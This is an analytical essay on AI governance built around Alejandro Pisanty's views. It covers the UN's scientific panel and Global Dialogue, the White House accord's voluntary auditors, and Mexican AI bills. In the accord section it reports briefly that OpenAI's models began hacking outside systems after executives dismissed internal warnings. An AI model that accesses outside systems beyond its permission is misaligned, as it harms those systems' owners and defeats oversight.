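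Wanda Muñoz told the same session that the UN, despite its problems, should lead if countries are to negotiate with some equality. (The transcript has her saying "we don't need it", but her argument makes sense only if she said the opposite.) Camelli and de Mooij (2026) also argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead. The old objections to America's role in ICANN support this position. A poor country with no large AI company has little influence over a federation of regulators, but it at least has a vote at the UN.

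The UN has since built something much smaller than an agency. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a scientific panel of 40 members published its first report on 1 July 2026. The panel gives governments facts, as the UN's climate panel does, and has no power to regulate. Participants in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The US government rejects the dialogue, which is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

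Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, complains that governments had the central role in Geneva while companies and civil society were only consulted. He quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS as saying that some major frontier developers were absent. The companies have been readier to join a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency announced on 2 July, a few days before the dialogue. Its members include senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, but nobody from civil society, and it will advocate rather than make rules. Companies apparently do take part when they don't have to give anything up, much as Pisanty and Campling would expect.

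The federated approach has not done well either. On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has no Western members and no role for companies or civil society. Several bodies now cover overlapping subjects, and participants in Geneva were already calling for a "dialogue of dialogues". A federation would need these bodies to work together, and few do so yet.

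### The White House accord

An agreement tested Pisanty's sequence nearly seven months after he set it out. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document that followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. President Trump called it "morally binding".

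The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert* (Beckedahl, 2026) reports that they will set the standards among themselves at regular meetings. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority will receive reports or impose sanctions. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define their own oversight.

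On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

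The accord closely fits the fourth step of the sequence, since it is about as weak as regulation involving an auditor can be. The earlier steps fit less well. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That looks more like the second step, in which an industry plays down a problem it knows about.

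It is also unclear how much the companies had to fear. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, but on the day of the signing Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. If companies concede only as much as they are afraid of losing, a weak threat would produce roughly the concessions the White House got. The accord does not create a regulator, so there is not yet one to weaken or capture.

Under the accord, each company will hire and pay its own auditor, which is the least reassuring arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An auditor of AI models could avoid repeating that failure if someone other than the company chose it, or if it could publish its findings without the company's consent.

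The accord is also not multistakeholder governance in Pisanty's sense, because a government and six companies made it, and users, civil society and independent engineers have no share in its decisions. According to Beckedahl, it closes with a concession that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. By then, the companies will have written the minimum standards that legislators are likely to start from.

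## What does he say about AI laws in Mexico, Europe and elsewhere?

Companies will fear regulation only if governments can write effective laws, and Pisanty has a low opinion of many of the AI laws being drafted, especially in Latin America. He objects mainly that lawmakers regulate AI without paying for the research and computers needed to build it. He has made this argument only in general terms. He names neither a Mexican bill nor the European Union's AI Act in his Riyadh remarks or his March 2026 messages, and he has no known comment on any particular Mexican bill. The bills can still be used to test his general claims about such laws.

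### Rules without research

In Riyadh in December 2024, Pisanty told his listeners that if their legislators want to regulate AI but are "not putting a lot of money into research and development", then "they are lying to you, they are cheating you", according to Digital Watch's transcript. In his view, countries that regulate without this investment act out of fear and mostly copy their rules from the places that developed the technology. He thinks they shut themselves out of innovation and end up getting AI only from abroad, "in subtle and uncontrolled ways".

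Suppose a country requires a certificate for every AI system. A large foreign company can pay lawyers to get one, or it can offer its chatbot over the internet from abroad. Its model may also be built into office software that the government already uses. A university team that wants to turn its model into a product has none of these options. So the country still uses AI, but has fewer people who know how it works.

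Pisanty gave no figures, and his point about investment is more convincing than his point about rules. Chips, electricity and salaries cost far more than a certificate, so most countries would struggle to build large models even without an AI law. Mexico has no general federal AI law, so such a law cannot be the reason Mexicans use foreign chatbots. Pisanty also has a professional interest here, since he used to run a public university's supercomputers.

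He named Denmark, Japan and Italy as countries that had recently put money into AI, and praised the idea of a major computing facility that everybody could use. Denmark and Italy belong to the European Union, which has one of the world's strictest AI laws. Their example supports his call for investment, but also suggests that a country can have both strict rules and good computers.

### Digital agency

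Pisanty took his alternative from a paper by Akash Kapur (spelled "Kapoor" in the transcript), a writer on technology policy. Pisanty and Luca Belli had heard the idea discussed two weeks earlier at New America, a think tank in Washington. By Pisanty's account, Kapur wants to replace the idea of digital sovereignty with "digital agency". Digital sovereignty usually means a state's control over the data, networks and technology companies within its borders. Pisanty concluded from the paper that a country should try to be powerful instead, even if it has to give up some sovereignty to work with other countries and universities. He added that science and technology have always developed this way.

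To protect its sovereignty, for instance, Mexico might order hospitals to keep their scans on Mexican servers and use only licensed software. To gain agency, it might pay UNAM to train a cancer-detection model with hospitals in Brazil and Spain, on a computer the three countries share. Mexico would have less control over the scans, but it would have people who could build such a model and tell when a foreign one worked poorly for Mexican patients.

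But partners can change their minds. In March 2026, Pisanty himself wrote that the United States was taking a "with me or against me" approach to AI, and that China was not far from it. A country that depends on another's chips or computers could lose access to them in a trade dispute. It could protect itself by having several partners or by keeping enough equipment at home to carry on alone, but the second option is close to what supporters of digital sovereignty already want.

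Renata Mielli, an adviser at Brazil's science ministry and chair of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, treated digital agency and sovereignty as compatible. In Riyadh she called for long-term research agreements and technology transfer between countries of the Global South to strengthen sovereignty. Those measures sound much like digital agency.

### Europe and other regions

Pisanty compared the world's regions in reply to Hadia Elminiawi, another member of the core values mailing list. On 6 March 2026, in the thread Crépin-Leblond started, she wrote that the internet's core values concern connectivity and architecture, while those emerging for AI concern ethics and effects on society. She also contrasted the internet's multistakeholder model with AI, which she called "heavily regulated and policy driven".

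Pisanty answered the next day that he only partially agreed. Her description was true of Europe, he thought, but less so elsewhere:

- The United States was deregulating innovation while controlling AI products as a matter of national security, and China was doing something similar by very different means.
- India was probably developing a somewhat different approach.
- Japan and Singapore wanted a balance more favourable to investment and innovation than Europe's.
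- Latin American countries and much of Africa were "way behind" in producing widely used services, but were turning out "tons of half-baked regulatory and legislative initiatives".

He concluded that approaches to AI differ more than approaches to the internet ever did.

Japan fits his description well, since its 2025 AI law promotes research and sets no fines. China fits it less well, because since 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to follow content rules and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment first. South Korea, which he left out, brought a general AI law into force in January 2026. Elminiawi's description therefore applies beyond Europe, though barely to the United States.

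Europe's main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Pisanty's general argument counts partly against the Act, because it is a single law for a great many kinds of AI, which he warns against. But his argument also partly supports the Act, because it sorts most kinds of AI by use and, for medical devices, builds on existing safety law, as he recommends.

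He also wrote that AI regulation was changing rapidly in each region. In Europe, the duties for high-risk systems were then due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed to postpone them.

### The Mexican bills

Mexican legislators have produced many AI bills, though whether they are half-baked depends on their content. Secihti, the science ministry, lists at least five from the three months to February 2024. In 2025, two Green Party members proposed separate general laws within three months of each other, the *Ley General para el Desarrollo Ético y Tecnológico de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Bautista Villegas, 2025) and the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025).

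*Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, a bill Loyola Vera wrote in May 2023, defined AI as the scientific discipline of creating programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind. He took this almost word for word from the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy. The definition suits a dictionary but is little help to a company that needs to know whether the bill covers its software.

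Loyola, a deputy of the conservative National Action Party, wanted every public or private organisation to report its use of AI and robots to a new ethics council, so a laboratory modelling molecules would have had the same duty as a police force using facial recognition. The council would have had 14 members, including two from business organisations and two from civil society. It could have reported breaches to another body, but Loyola set no penalties and no budget. The Chamber's science committee was still working on the bill in October 2023 (Cámara de Diputados, 2023). By then Loyola was saying that Mexico had the talent to write its own code and develop products it could patent, but his bill included no money for this.

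In February 2026, Ruiz Ruiz, a senator from the governing party, Morena, proposed a more ambitious law. Her *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* would regulate AI throughout the public and private sectors. Its 44 articles define AI twice, first as a branch of computing and later as any system that can do tasks requiring human intelligence. The second definition includes the automated analysis of text or images, so it could cover a spam filter.

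"Half-baked" seems a fair description of Ruiz's proposed law. It would create a regulatory agency under the science ministry to classify AI systems by risk, write technical rules and investigate complaints. Penalties would range from a reprimand to closing a platform, with fines "proportional" to the harm, risk or profit but no minimum or maximum. Running a system without the certification or registration "required in this law" would be an offence, but no article requires either or explains how to get one. Using an unauthorised high-risk system would also be an offence, but Ruiz neither defines high risk nor explains how to get authorisation. The law would take effect the day after its publication, while the agency would have 180 days to open. For up to six months, companies could therefore be breaking the law because the agency that issues permits had not opened.

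Pisanty's charge of copying is only partly right about this bill. In her preamble, Ruiz relies on the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and calls the Union the key actor in guiding the technology, and her ban on subliminal manipulation resembles one in the AI Act. But the bill also has a chapter on "neurorights", which protect people from technology that interacts with the brain. Chile pioneered these by amending its constitution in 2021. Europe also doesn't fit well with Pisanty's claim that countries copy the places where AI was developed, since most of the leading models come from the United States and China.

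Pisanty's criticism about money holds. Ruiz warns that Mexico will fall behind economies that "already legislate and invest" in AI, but her bill provides no new research funds. It would have the science ministry coordinate how research funds are allocated.

Another proposal addresses his concerns better. The Senate presented it in 2026 after consulting experts for ten months. El Cronista reports that it would create a national fund for developing AI and offer tax breaks, loans and guarantees to Mexican projects. Small companies would get help adopting AI. The proposal classifies offences as minor, serious or very serious, and a new national authority would certify systems and impose penalties. An advisory council would include business, universities and civil society.

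Nobody can yet tell how much money the fund would receive. Some of the prohibitions are also broad. According to El Cronista's summary, one bans operating autonomous systems "capable of" seriously harming people. Read literally, that includes self-driving cars and surgical robots, however safe they are in practice.

A bill without a budget also doesn't prove that a government refuses to invest, because the money may come from elsewhere. Vocero reports that Rolando Zapata Bello, who chairs the Senate's commission on AI, said a basic law and a national strategy would be two different documents. Testing Pisanty's charge properly would require comparing the laws with what Mexico spends.

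### Who has the power to legislate?

None of the general bills has become law, and it is unclear whether Congress can pass one under Article 73 of the constitution, which lists the subjects on which it may legislate. Loyola argued in 2023 that section XVII, which covers information and communication technologies, already gave Congress the power. Others disagreed, and in May 2024 a deputy from another opposition party proposed adding AI to the article, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Facultar al Congreso a legislar sobre inteligencia artificial, pide PRD* (2024).

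La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez Godoy of Morena proposed amending section XVII. She had proposed a federal AI law in April 2025. According to Reyes in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, her reasons were that no federal AI bill had advanced since 2023, while at least seven states had passed their own AI laws since 2024. She warned that without federal authority, Mexico was heading for "32 parallel regimes", one for each state and one for the capital. Once the reform passed, Congress would consult the state legislatures on a national law.

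Changing the constitution takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers and approval by most state legislatures. In mid-September, La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) still tied progress on an AI law to approval of the reform. There is no known report since then that the reform has passed.

Chile has moved faster. In July 2026 its lower house approved an AI bill in principle with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and deals with deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people).

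Mexico does not need a constitutional reform to regulate AI sector by sector, because Congress can already amend existing federal laws. ECIJA's *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a presidential proposal to change 217 articles of the industrial property law, partly to stop people from using AI to copy trademarks and designs. Another would amend copyright and labour law to require consent and fair pay when AI clones an actor's voice. Both are closer to the approach Pisanty recommends, though he has not commented on either. According to El Cronista, the Mexican Internet Association warned that the wording of the voice-cloning reform could have unforeseen effects on innovation.

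### Rights and remedies

Wanda Muñoz, who spoke in Riyadh on Pisanty's recommendation, made the main case there against his priorities. She objected to the usual talk of balancing risk against innovation because the benefits go mostly to a privileged few and the harm to people already marginalised. She wanted the law to guarantee accountability, remedy and reparation when AI violates someone's rights, and said this was possibly the leading demand in a study that had consulted more than 200 people on five continents. She believed these protections required regulation.

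Muñoz does not simply copy foreign rules. She was one of nine Mexican experts who wrote *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024), a set of policy recommendations for Mexico. Her argument also applies whether or not a country builds AI. Someone who loses a benefit because of a biased program needs a remedy whether the program came from Monterrey or California, and building a new supercomputer will not provide that remedy.

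Mielli, too, held that AI should rest on "effective laws and regulations" that protect basic rights. She acknowledged that general principles are hard to put into practice and wanted each country to adapt its rules to local conditions. Pisanty could accept much of this, since he objects to copied rules. But she thought national laws were needed both to gain the benefits of AI and to protect against it, while he worries that such laws will keep the benefits out.

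Pisanty relies on liability and government purchasing rules, which would meet part of Muñoz's demand. Purchasing rules may prevent some of the harm, and liability would let victims claim compensation. But victims would have to know what happened to them, and a woman whose application for a benefit is rejected may never learn that a program ranked it, let alone that it ranks women lower. Government purchasing rules also would not cover a private employer that uses a similar program to choose its staff.

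Parts of Ruiz's bill would help with this. AI providers would have to keep a register of discriminatory incidents and correct their systems, and people could object to automated processing of their data that significantly affected them. The agency could investigate complaints and fine providers. But the bill does not provide for compensation, so a victim who wanted it would still have to rely on the liability law that Pisanty recommends.
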